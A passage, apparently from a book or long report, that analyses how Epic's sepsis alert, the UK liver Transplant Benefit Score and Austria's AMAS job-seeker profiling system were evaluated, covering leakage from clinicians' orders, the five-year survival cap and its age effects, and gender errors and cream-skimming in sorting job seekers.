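Suppose doctors order antibiotics for 80% of patients with sepsis before the illness meets the formal criteria, and for 10% of other patients. A model that used only this order would have an AUROC (the chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, counting ties as half) of 0.85. Before any orders went in, all patients would have the same score and the AUROC would be 0.5. The model would do well in a test that included scores from after the orders, yet it would never give a doctor any new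 information.

Epic's choice of outcome pushed the model in the same direction. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who helped lead an earlier evaluation, told Michigan Medicine that Epic had defined the onset of sepsis as the time the clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis as and when clinicians recognised it. But "we know that clinicians miss sepsis", Singh said. This is label-choice bias, as with health spending, but here the recorded outcome is least accurate for patients whose sepsis doctors recognise late or never.

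### One model, three cut-off times

Kamran and colleagues analysed 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. For each, they took the highest score before a cut-off time, to imitate an alert that fires when the score first crosses the threshold. They repeated this with different cut-offs. The strictest kept only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis and before staff had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis).

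| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The second row shows the usual test of whether a model predicts sepsis in advance. But in 84.8% of sepsis cases at Michigan, staff had placed at least one of these orders before the criteria were met, so many of the "early" scores in that row came after staff had begun to act. In the third row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients in the study.

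The model had flagged about 2,980 of the 3,766 patients with sepsis by the end of their stays, but only about 750 before staff acted or the patient met the criteria. The other 2,200 or so count as successes in the whole-stay figures, which obscures how often the model missed untreated patients, the ones an alert could help most. These are hard cases partly because their records contain less information. Taking the highest score from each stay hides even more of the misses, because a patient the model missed at first still counts as a high scorer once the treatment appears in the record.

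The earlier Michigan evaluation, which Healthcare Innovation reported in 2021, covered 2,552 patients with sepsis, of whom the model missed 1,709. Of those it missed, 60% still received antibiotics on time, meaning before onset or within three hours after it. Of the 843 it flagged, 183 did not receive them on time. These figures imply that the model caught about 39% of the patients who received timely antibiotics, but only about 21% of those who did not, who most needed an alert.

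### How much of the fall comes from leakage

The model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 without the doctors' orders, but this does not prove that the model depended on them, because predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when the first sign of treatment appeared, and 79 when they met the criteria for sepsis.

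In the first of two checks, Kamran and colleagues divided the sepsis cases into five bands by the number of orders available when treatment began. In every band the model did worse before treatment than before the criteria were met, though the gap was smaller in bands with more orders. This suggests that a shortage of data explains part of the drop. The check cannot determine how much, because even within a band the model could use more data at the later cut-off than at the earlier one.

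The second check is more informative. The researchers built a simple baseline model, also a penalised logistic regression, from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The difference of 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much leakage added to the fall in Epic's model. That is less than half of the fall, but it was enough to put Epic's model behind the much simpler baseline on the scores that mattered.

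Taking each patient's highest score also favors patients who were scored more times. Patients with sepsis reached the criteria after a median of 5 hours, whereas patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. At one score every 20 minutes, that is 15 scores against 258. If every score were an independent random number, the highest of all 273 would belong to the patient with sepsis only 15 times in 273, for an AUROC of about 0.05. Over whole stays, patients with sepsis would have more scores, because they stayed for a median of 268 hours, and random scores would produce an AUROC of about 0.76.

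Real scores change slowly and depend on the patient's condition, so the distortion must be far smaller than this. Still, it raises the figures in the first row of the table and lowers those in the other two, and a useless model would no longer have an AUROC of 0.5. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, measured the effect with a different model in intensive care. They paired each patient without sepsis with one who developed it, and ended both records at the same time after admission. This raised the AUROC based on each patient's highest score by 0.04 on American data and by 0.08 on data from Berlin.

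A correction of that size would move the Michigan result from 0.47 to between 0.51 and 0.55, and the right correction could be larger, since the gap between 5 and 86 hours is wide. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes the model's accuracy before treatment as no better than a coin toss. That may be slightly too harsh, and the data do not show that the model ranked patients worse than chance. The sensitivity of 20% is more reliable because it does not depend on how long other patients stayed. Four in five patients with sepsis had not triggered an alert by the time staff began to act or the criteria were met. The comparison with the baseline model is also fairly reliable, because both models were tested with the same cut-offs.

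### An onset time that comes too late

Even a sepsis model free of leakage can alert too late if it predicts the wrong moment. Many sepsis models learn to predict onset under Sepsis-3, the current international definition, which requires organ function to worsen around the time of a suspected infection. For *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres when they would start antibiotics in scenarios based on eight real cases. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). A model that predicted onset perfectly three hours ahead would have prompted treatment about four hours later than these clinicians wanted.

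The survey covered only eight cases, and deciding on paper is easier than deciding at the bedside. All eight patients had sepsis, so the survey does not show how many patients without sepsis the same clinicians would have treated just as early. It does suggest that an alert a few hours before the official onset, which developers often report as an achievement, may come no earlier than clinicians would have started treatment anyway.

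### The second version

Epic released a new version of the model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add the outputs of many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Epic also adopted the Sepsis-3 definition. It told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. The inputs still include medicines given and procedures performed, so leakage remains possible.

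The updated model did well in the largest independent test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. The AUROC before sepsis onset ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Excluding scores from after the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order lowered it only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The original model did worse at every site, at 0.65 to 0.84, and its performance fell when the same scores were excluded. The updated model therefore seems to rank patients well without relying on these orders, but most of its alerts are still false. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

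Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied the Michigan time restriction to 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts, where the second version ran without showing its scores to staff. Under Sepsis-3, keeping only scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not reduce the AUROC, but they had already set the Sepsis-3 onset at the culture or the antibiotics, so the restriction had few further scores to exclude. Keeping only scores from before the first lactate test reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure of precision rose at the same time, which suggests that the mix of patients had changed and that leakage was not the only cause.

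The scoring method matters for the second version too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, tested it without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. Its AUROC was 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when each score was judged on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The highest-score method probably made the model look better here, not worse, because the data included emergency department visits and patients without sepsis stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours. Hospitals often mute further alerts for a period after each one to spare their staff, so an early false alarm can silence a later correct one. In a simulation that muted alerts for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

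All these tests of the second version leave out patients whose sepsis went untreated, because Sepsis-3, as hospitals compute it from their records, counts an infection only if staff ordered a culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their data. They also excluded patients who met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them, and at Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 therefore applies only to patients whose sepsis doctors eventually recognised and for whom the model had adequate data.

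The second version has not fully replaced the first. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals using the new model and more than 100 organisations still using the original.

### Whether patients did better

Epic responded to the 2024 study mainly by arguing that outcomes matter more than accuracy statistics. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations that used the same model in different workflows had cut the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Dutta and colleagues point out that the 44% comes from a before-and-after study that identified sepsis from billing codes. If an alert leads staff to diagnose and bill for more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases falls even if nobody's treatment improves.

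A randomised project in the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland provides better support for Epic. Patients whose staff could see the warnings received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients under usual care. This is compatible with the Michigan findings. A doctor may suspect sepsis and order a lactate test, but then wait for the result before giving antibiotics. An alert during that wait may speed up treatment even though it adds no new information about the patient.

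The preprint *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports much larger benefits. It compared two sets of inpatient encounters at one health system: 86,884 from before staff could see the scores and 14,254 from the four months afterwards. Models trained on the earlier encounters estimated the outcomes expected in the later period without the alert. Mortality was 1.21%, compared with an expected 1.82%, and 43.5% of patients received antibiotics, compared with an expected 47.0%.

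The fall in antibiotic use is evidence against the fear that alerts lead to overtreatment. The fall in mortality is hard to credit to the alert alone. Deaths among *all* inpatients fell by a third, and sepsis contributes to only about a third of hospital deaths, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly every death in which sepsis played a part. Something else probably changed as well. The later period ran from late August to late December, which left out the second half of winter, and recorded sepsis was less common in it. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* notes that the evidence that sepsis alerts reduce mortality comes from non-randomised studies.

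### Testing predictions while they can still matter

The Michigan method applies to any model that makes repeated predictions about people whom someone else is also monitoring. The evaluator names the decision the model is meant to change, then evaluates only the predictions made while they could still change it. For an alert meant to prompt suspicion of sepsis, the cut-off is the first test or treatment that shows clinicians already suspect it. For an alert meant to speed up antibiotics, the cut-off is the antibiotic order, so scores from after a lactate test still count. The choice of cut-off affected the original model's AUROC, which was 0.49 for predictions made before the first diagnostic order and 0.55 for those made before the first order for antibiotics or fluids.

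People without the outcome need a comparable cut-off, which Do and colleagues' pairing method provides. Developers can also leave records from after treatment began out of the training data, which gives the model less opportunity to rely on them.

Timestamps remain an imperfect guide to what doctors were thinking. A doctor may worry about a patient for hours before ordering anything, or may order a lactate test as routine. No cut-off can account for patients whose sepsis was never recorded. To find them, physicians would have to review the charts of at least a sample of patients who received no antibiotics.

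## Liver allocation by predicted benefit in the UK

The score that allocates many donated livers in the UK counts only the first five years of a patient's survival, but most recipients live longer than that. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025*, 83% of adults who have a planned first transplant from a deceased donor are still alive after five years.

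NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation in the UK, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme in March 2018. Until then it had offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. Doctors measured need with UKELD, a formula that combines a few blood tests. A higher score means more severe disease, and 49 is the usual minimum for joining the waiting list. The new scheme ranks patients nationally by how much they are likely to benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant expects the scheme to yield more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme* page.

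### One survival prediction minus another

The Transplant Benefit Score applies to livers from brain-dead donors. Patients with a more urgent need, such as those with sudden liver failure, come first. If none of them takes the liver, software scores the adults on the national list, using 21 facts about each patient and seven about the donor. One model predicts how long the patient would live without a transplant, and another predicts how long the patient would live with this liver. The score is the second prediction minus the first. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if that patient's centre declines it, the offer passes to the patient with the next-highest score.

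Both models are regressions, in which a weighted sum of measurements shifts a standard survival curve up or down. Let W(t) be the predicted probability that a patient is still alive after t days without a transplant, and T(t) the same probability with one. The score is the area between the two curves over five years, or 1,826 days:

TBS = ∫₀¹⁸²⁶ [T(t) − W(t)] dt

The area under a survival curve is an expected number of days alive, so the score is the expected number of extra days of life that the transplant would bring within five years. Unlike the pass rate in the tutoring example, the score subtracts the outcome expected without the intervention, so a patient who would do well without a transplant gains no priority for that.

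The developers seem to have chosen the five-year limit because "data were readily available" for that length of follow-up but not for longer, according to an explanation quoted by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The paper also quotes a patient group that objected in 2015, three years before the launch, that the limit would understate the years of life younger patients stood to gain.

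### What a five-year limit does to the ranking

Take two patients whose futures are known exactly, so that no prediction can be wrong.

| | Survival without a transplant | Survival with a transplant | Gain within five years | Gain over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patient | 3 years | 35 years | 2 years | 32 years |
| Older patient | 1 year | 12 years | 4 years | 11 years |

The older patient gets the liver under the five-year limit, although the younger patient would get it if the whole lifetime counted. Both would survive five years with a transplant, so both get the maximum credit of five years, and their ranking depends only on how soon each would die without one.

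With a ten-year limit, the older patient would still rank first, gaining nine years to the younger patient's seven. The younger patient moves ahead only when the limit exceeds fourteen years, because the older patient's gain stops growing at year twelve and the younger one needs two more years to catch up. In practice, survival is uncertain and some older recipients die within ten years, so a longer limit would narrow the gap sooner. Even so, a few more years of follow-up data might change the ranking less than critics of the cap expect.

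This is a form of label-choice bias, as with health spending. If the target is years of life gained, counting only the years before a cut-off understates the younger patient's gain by 30 years and the older patient's by seven. But the cap alone does not rank younger patients below older ones who are equally close to death. If the younger patient would also die within a year without a transplant, both would score four. There must be another reason why younger patients with severe disease get low scores.

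### Scores by age

The main evidence on age is a modelling study that Attia, Webb and colleagues published in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* in 2024. They started with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete data and disease severe enough for the waiting list. They combined the patients' ages and blood results with representative synthetic data and calculated what the score's two models would predict.

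| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two age groups were equally ill as measured by UKELD and by two versions of MELD, the severity measure that the United States and much of continental Europe use. Yet the older group's median benefit score was nearly twice the younger group's. Three quarters of the older patients scored above 1,116, while three quarters of the younger ones scored below 1,095.

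Nearly all of this gap comes from the waiting-list model. The two groups' predicted survival differs by 598 days without a transplant, but by only 26 days with one. Because the limit is 1,826 days and most patients survive that long after a transplant, the post-transplant model can distinguish only slightly between them. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, which they find ironic because including survival after transplant was supposed to be the main advantage over the old system.

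The waiting-list model may be partly right about age. UKELD and MELD leave age out, and older patients may well cope worse with the same degree of liver failure, so two patients with the same score can have different risks of dying. However, short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may make the model's predictions inaccurate, according to the study. Patients leave those data when they receive a transplant. If the sickest tend to leave first, the model has to infer how long they would have lived without a transplant from the patients who stayed.

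Waiting times changed as these scores would suggest. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported in 2023 that patients aged 26 to 39 had waited an average of 172 days before the scheme, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. The gap had since grown to 156 days. The "four times" in the headline matches the growth of this gap, not the length of the wait. A longer wait does not necessarily make younger patients more likely to die, but the surgeon Nigel Heaton told the BBC that they deteriorate on the list, which makes a successful transplant less likely, and that some die before they get one.

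### Testing the score with invented patients

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, found the pattern without a dataset. She had been waiting for a liver since 2021 when she learned that an algorithm would decide her place in the queue. According to Narayanan and colleagues, who cite a *Financial Times* investigation of her case, health service staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand the algorithm. She then came across a web calculator for the score, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team, and could see how the score changed with age.

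The same approach works for any score that an outsider can run. The tester invents a patient, records the score, then changes one attribute and runs it again. For a scarce resource, the tester also needs to know the score at which an offer becomes likely. The tester then makes an invented patient of each age more and more ill until the score reaches that level. Comparing the severity needed at each age shows how ill each group has to be before it is likely to get help. A group is shut out if no possible severity is enough.

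In the Edinburgh study, older patients could reach a score that would probably bring an offer while their UKELD was still below 49, too low to join the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates highly urgent disease. This is a very large difference in how ill people have to become, though less absolute than the claim of Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority "no matter how ill".

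*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) drew attention to results that made no medical sense. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the waiting-list model predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it. A longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score, and in the scheme's first three years, livers allocated by score rarely went to patients with cancer.

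The developers fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different data sources, and the people in the cancer data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look sensible alone, so reading the regression weights would not have revealed this contradiction. Someone would have had to put the same patient through both models to see it.

Unlike the audit of the health spending score, tests of this kind can be run without records of what happened to real patients, and they don't need the source code either. However, some invented patients combine measurements that never occur together in real people, and the score needed to get an offer varies with the donor and with who else is waiting. More importantly, the tests show how a score responds to an attribute but not whether the response is wrong. A model that predicts cancer will lengthen a patient's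 life is clearly wrong, but a higher score for an older patient could reflect a modelling error, a true difference in risk or a decision about whose years to count.

### Deaths on the waiting list

There is good evidence for the scheme on its other aim, reducing deaths. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how its developers chose the score. They fitted the two models to national registry data, then simulated allocation for a separate set of patients by predicted survival without a transplant, by predicted survival after one, and by the difference between the two. They judged the difference best, based on waiting-list deaths and years of life. In the scheme's first two years, waiting-list mortality was significantly lower than in the period before, and survival after transplant did not get worse.

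The 2024 study by Attia, Webb and colleagues criticises the new system but also notes that mortality became more equal across ages as livers moved from younger to older patients. This matters for judging fairness because a comparison of waiting times alone makes the old system look better for younger patients but omits its larger differences in death rates by age.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the score, because the change to national offering happened at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national offering helped by directing livers to very ill patients in regions that previously had too few livers. The developers' simulation isolates the choice of score, but it has to use predicted survival for patients who receive a liver in the simulation and did not receive one in reality.

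Later figures are less favourable than those from the first two years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) groups patients by the year they joined the list. In the groups that joined after the launch, between 6% and 12% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year, compared with 10% to 11% before. Within two years the range was 9% to 14%, compared with 12% to 14% before. Some groups did clearly better than before, and at least one did no better. The pandemic makes these figures difficult to interpret, because centres suspended named offers for several months in 2020 and took non-urgent patients off the active list in early 2021. One-year survival after transplant did not change significantly.

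The same review shows that the score decides only a minority of liver transplants from deceased donors. Over seven and a half years, 2,389 of the 6,623 transplants went to patients whom the scheme had named on its main list for chronic liver disease and cancer. Centres still allocate livers from donors who died after their circulation stopped, which accounted for another 1,699 transplants. The scheme also allocates a random 10% of the livers that reach the stage of planned adult transplants to patients with "variant syndromes", which are reasons for a transplant that the usual measures of liver failure do not capture well, such as unbearable itching.

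### Whether the limit is a fair choice

Better models would have removed the cancer error, but they would not settle whether to count survival beyond five years. In the example of the two patients, the five-year limit reversed their order even though every prediction was perfect. Whether to keep the limit depends on what the scheme is for. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes urgency (how soon a patient will die without a transplant), utility (how long the patient will live with one) and benefit (the difference between the two).

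NHS Blood and Transplant describes its score as a measure of benefit, but often defends the results by appealing to urgency. Its chief nurse, Olive McGowan, told the BBC that the service had to prevent deaths on the waiting list and "transplant those who are most in need". That is a respectable aim, and someone who accepts it has little reason to object to the cap, because urgency does not depend on how long people live after a transplant. But it is a different aim from maximising years of life, and the service could pursue it with a simpler score.

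Anyone who cares about years of life also has a reason to hesitate before removing the limit, because the score compares a transplant now with no transplant ever. A younger patient who can survive for three years may get another liver in that time, while an older patient who would die within one year probably will not. Giving this liver to the older patient and the next to the younger could save both. A lifetime score would put the younger patient first even when that patient could safely wait.

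This argument works only if the next liver does come. In a national queue, newly listed older patients can keep overtaking a younger patient until the younger one is extremely ill. The score also leaves out the harm of waiting, because it counts a day of severe illness on the list as equal to a day of good health after a transplant. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient organisations, one patient who had waited more than three years described losing work, income and any social life, and another had planned suicide. The organisations asked for the score to include quality of life and to give more weight to years gained after the five-year limit.

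Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that any adjustment in favour of one group "will inevitably disadvantage another group". This is largely true when the number of livers is fixed, as it was for the shared nurses' hours in the theoretical model. The present five-year limit therefore also favours one group over another, and needs as much justification as a change would. The developers chose five years because data were scarce in the years before 2018, but that scarcity is not a reason to give a liver to one patient rather than another.

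### Revisions so far and the planned replacement

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) re-estimated the models in October 2022. Narayanan and colleagues describe this change as a correction of the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023 NHSBT also removed inpatient status as a factor in the models for patients without cancer. Neither change removed the five-year limit. The patient organisations were still asking in April 2025 whether the cancer correction had worked.

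Narayanan and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the age gap: collect better data, constrain the score so that the ages of recipients match what society considers fair, or stop using age. They like the last option least, though they think it may be the easiest to defend to the public. If older patients die sooner than younger ones at the same measured severity, a score that ignores age will underestimate their need, and more of them may die waiting.

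A formal review of the scheme in 2025 nevertheless moved partly in that direction. PSC Support's *NLOS* statement of September 2025 responds to a draft of the review's report. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. By its account, the draft recommended a need-based score that would include factors beyond UKELD, possibly quality of life, and would not use age as an unadjusted variable. The draft also recommended an appeals process and a calculator that would let people work out their own priority, so anyone on the list could run tests with invented patients.

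The charity welcomed these proposals but wanted centres to keep control of livers from donors after circulatory death until the new system had proved fair, because doctors had used these livers to help patients whom the score disadvantaged. It also complained that some approved changes to the scheme had gone more than five years without being implemented. Around the end of 2025, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 letter on implausible results, would lead implementation. Manas gave no date for a new score.

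## Sorting Austrian job seekers by their chance of finding work

Public employment services help people find work through advice, training and subsidised jobs, but rarely have enough places for everyone who might benefit. Funders often judge these programmes by their placement rate, the share of participants who find a job. As in the tutoring example, a programme can raise its rate by choosing people who would have found work anyway. Economists studied this practice, known as cream-skimming, in the United States decades before Austria's employment service built an algorithm to sort its clients.

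### Cream-skimming in US job training

From 1983 to 2000, the Job Training Partnership Act funded training for poor and unemployed Americans. The government set performance standards for local training centres, based mainly on how many trainees had a job soon after leaving and what they earned. Centres that exceeded the standards received extra money, which gave them a reason to choose the most employable applicants.

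The evidence suggests that programme staff favoured applicants with good prospects less than one might expect. *What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1996) studied admissions to the programme at a centre in Corpus Christi, Texas. Staff there tended to favour applicants with poor prospects, despite the incentive to do the opposite. This was only one centre, but it shows that people who run a programme can resist the measure used to judge them.

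*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) used data from a randomised experiment to estimate how much trainees gained from the programme. Centres responded to the standards, but the efficiency gains and losses from cream-skimming were small. A bigger problem was that the short-term measures were only weakly related to long-term gains, and sometimes negatively. A centre with a high placement rate therefore may not have helped its trainees much.

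A selection that loses little efficiency can still be unfair. If everyone gains about the same from training, choosing the most employable applicants barely reduces the total number of people who find work, but those with the worst prospects still go without training.

### Three groups and two predictions

In October 2018, the Public Employment Service Austria (AMS) announced a system that would estimate every client's chance of finding work. The system is called AMAS, from the German for "labour market opportunities assistance system", but most Austrians know it as the AMS algorithm. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) is the developers' description of the method. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the system from this and other official documents.

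Like Epic's first sepsis model, AMAS used logistic regression. Its inputs included age, gender, citizenship, education, health, past employment and the state of the regional labour market. A short-term model predicted whether a person would have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and a long-term model predicted at least 180 days within two years. Both had separate versions for people with complete work records, people with patchy ones, people with a "migration background" and young adults. Each group's version was further divided by twelve points in a spell of unemployment, which made 96 models in all.

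| Group | Predicted chance | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A | Short-term chance above 66% | Fewer programme places, because these clients should find work without them |
| B | Everyone else | Most of the spending on training and other programmes |
| C | Long-term chance below 25% | Fewer programme places, and supervision by an outside organisation |

According to the agency's own talking points, AMS wanted outside providers to take over intensive one-to-one care for people with low chances (group C), which would free its staff to work on placement and on clients with medium chances. Someone with severe debts or poor health may get more from patient counselling than from a computer course, so this plan did not necessarily mean neglect. However, Allhutter and colleagues note that the agency designed these alternatives to use fewer resources, and that the responsible ministry expected AMAS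 to make budget cuts possible.

### How efficiency moves help away from the hardest cases

The agency justified the three groups by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for the job prospects of people in A or C. Suppose a training place raises a person's chance of work by 15 percentage points in group B and by five in group C. Moving 100 places from C to B would then put ten more people in work at no extra cost. An agency that wants to get as many people as possible into work for its money would keep moving places until group B needed no more or the gains in the two groups were equal.

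This reasoning is sound if the gains differ that much and if jobs within the chosen period are all that matters. Both conditions are open to doubt. Group C may include people who would gain 30 points, even if its average gain is five. Some people also need more than two years of help before they can hold a job, and an evaluation that stops at two years would count that help as a failure.

The agency's performance targets could have strengthened the effect. According to slides for its staff (AMS, 2020), the agency left the low-chance group out of its success indicators for that year. Excluding hard cases from a placement score is a reasonable defence against cream-skimming because it removes the penalty for accepting them, but it also removes the reward for helping them.

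### Accuracy that could improve when help is withdrawn

The developers reported the *precision* of their predictions, meaning the share of people placed in a group who belonged there. It was 80% to 84% for group A and 81% to 91% for group C. At those rates, 9 to 19 of every 100 people placed in group C would in fact find lasting work within two years.

Allhutter and colleagues object that precision alone does not count the people a model wrongly leaves out of a group. Suppose 30 of 100 job seekers will find work quickly. One model puts 30 people in group A, 24 of them correctly, and another puts 10 there, 8 of them correctly. Both have a precision of 80%, but the first model misses 6 of the people who will find work quickly and the second misses 22.

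Precision can also mislead when the predictions affect who gets help. Suppose that with the usual support, 15 of every 100 people in group C find work, so the prediction is right for 85. If the agency withdraws the support and only ten find work, precision rises to 90%, and the model appears to have improved because the agency stopped helping people. Retraining on the new outcomes would then lower the predicted chances of similar people, much as in the model of users who leave a service that works badly for them. Austria's Ombudsman Board, quoted by Allhutter and colleagues, made the related point that if the low predictions were right, the agency's existing support had not improved these people's prospects.

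### Young women in the high-chance group

In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: The AMAS Case*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) reported the first test of AMAS on independent data. They rebuilt the young-adult version from published coefficients and tested it on about 200 people, the 30% they had set aside from a sample of 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna. The model classified about 67% of them correctly.

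This is a poor result, though most of the errors would not have deprived anyone of help. Only about a third of the young people found work within the set period, so a rule that put all of them in the group with full support would also have been right about two thirds of the time. The published error rates imply that about 28 of every 100 people found work although the model predicted they would not, and would have received support they did not need. About five in 100 were put in the high-chance group but did not find work, and would have missed out on help they needed.

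Nearly all of them were women. In the test data, about 39% of young women and 30% of young men found work, but the model exaggerated this difference. The reported ratios imply that it put about 21% of women and under 2% of men in the high-chance group. Among people who did not find work, the share wrongly placed in that group was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. That gap amounts to roughly ten women in this test set, so the direction of the error is more reliable than its exact size.

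Critics of AMAS had complained of the opposite. The illustrative model that its developers published in 2018 had a coefficient of −0.14 for women, which lowers their predicted chance. The agency's president defended such figures as reflecting the "harsh reality" of the labour market. The two findings are compatible because they come from different versions of the model. In the young-adult version, the coefficient for women is +0.20, but a coefficient of −1.05 applies to care obligations, which AMAS counted only for women. A young woman without children therefore scores 0.20 higher than an otherwise identical man, and a young mother scores 0.85 lower.

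A negative coefficient can lead to more or less support, depending on which cut-off a person's score is near. A coefficient of −0.14 turns a predicted chance of 67% into about 64%, which would move a woman from group A to group B and give her more help. In a long-term model, the same coefficient would turn 26% into about 23% and move her from B to C, where she would get less. The published coefficient belonged to a short-term model, so only the first effect follows from it directly.

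Achterhold and colleagues also tried to correct the gap between women and men. One method set a different threshold for each sex, which cut the gap from 19 points to four and lowered the model's accuracy only from 67% to 64%. However, the share of people without work whom the model wrongly placed in the high-chance group rose from 7% to 11%. The figures imply that this share fell from about 19% to 14% among women and rose from almost nothing to about 10% among men, so much of the narrowing came from wrongly placing more men in the high-chance group.

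The practical effect on young people is doubtful because, according to Allhutter and colleagues, the agency had said that people under 25 would keep full support whichever group they were in. If it had kept to that, the women in the high-chance group would not have lost any support. The study is therefore better evidence of how unevenly even such a simple model can err than of who would have lost help in Austria.

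### Three rules for choosing whom to help

An agency with too few places on a programme could offer them to the people with the lowest predicted chance of finding work, the people with the highest, or the people who would gain most from the programme. In a hypothetical example, a programme has 100 places for 400 job seekers, 100 from each of four types. Without the programme, 165 of the 400 would find work.

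| Type | Chance without the programme | Chance with it | Gain | Total jobs if this type gets all the places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 75% | 80% | 5 points | 170 |
| Q | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 175 |
| R | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 190 |
| S | 10% | 18% | 8 points | 173 |

A programme that helps the people with the lowest chance of finding work would choose S, one that helps those with the highest chance would choose P, and one that selects by gain would choose R. The placement rate would be 80% for P, 55% for R and 18% for S, so a funder who looked only at that rate would prefer P, even though it creates the fewest jobs.

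AMAS combined two cut-offs to try to find the people who would gain most. If we assume for simplicity that each person has a single predicted chance, P falls into group A and S into group C, while Q and R share the places in group B. Splitting those places evenly leads to about 183 jobs, which is more than choosing by the highest or the lowest chance, but fewer than choosing by gain.

Suppose a different programme would raise S's chance from 10% to 40%. S would then gain the most, and giving S all the places would lead to 195 jobs. AMAS would still put S in group C, because S's chance without help has not changed. Its efficiency depended on the agency being right that gains were largest in the middle, and the agency could not check this from the model's predictions. The Transplant Benefit Score at least subtracts a prediction without treatment from one with it. AMAS predicted only whether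 people would find work, using data on clients who had received whatever support caseworkers chose to give them.

Estimates of each person's gain would probably be rough and would not settle what is fair. Someone who thinks the worst-off should come first might accept 173 jobs instead of 190 to give S a chance. Such choices matter even when the predictions stay the same. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: A German Case Study*, Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021) found that different policies for classifying job seekers had very different implications for fairness.

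### Better predictions or more places

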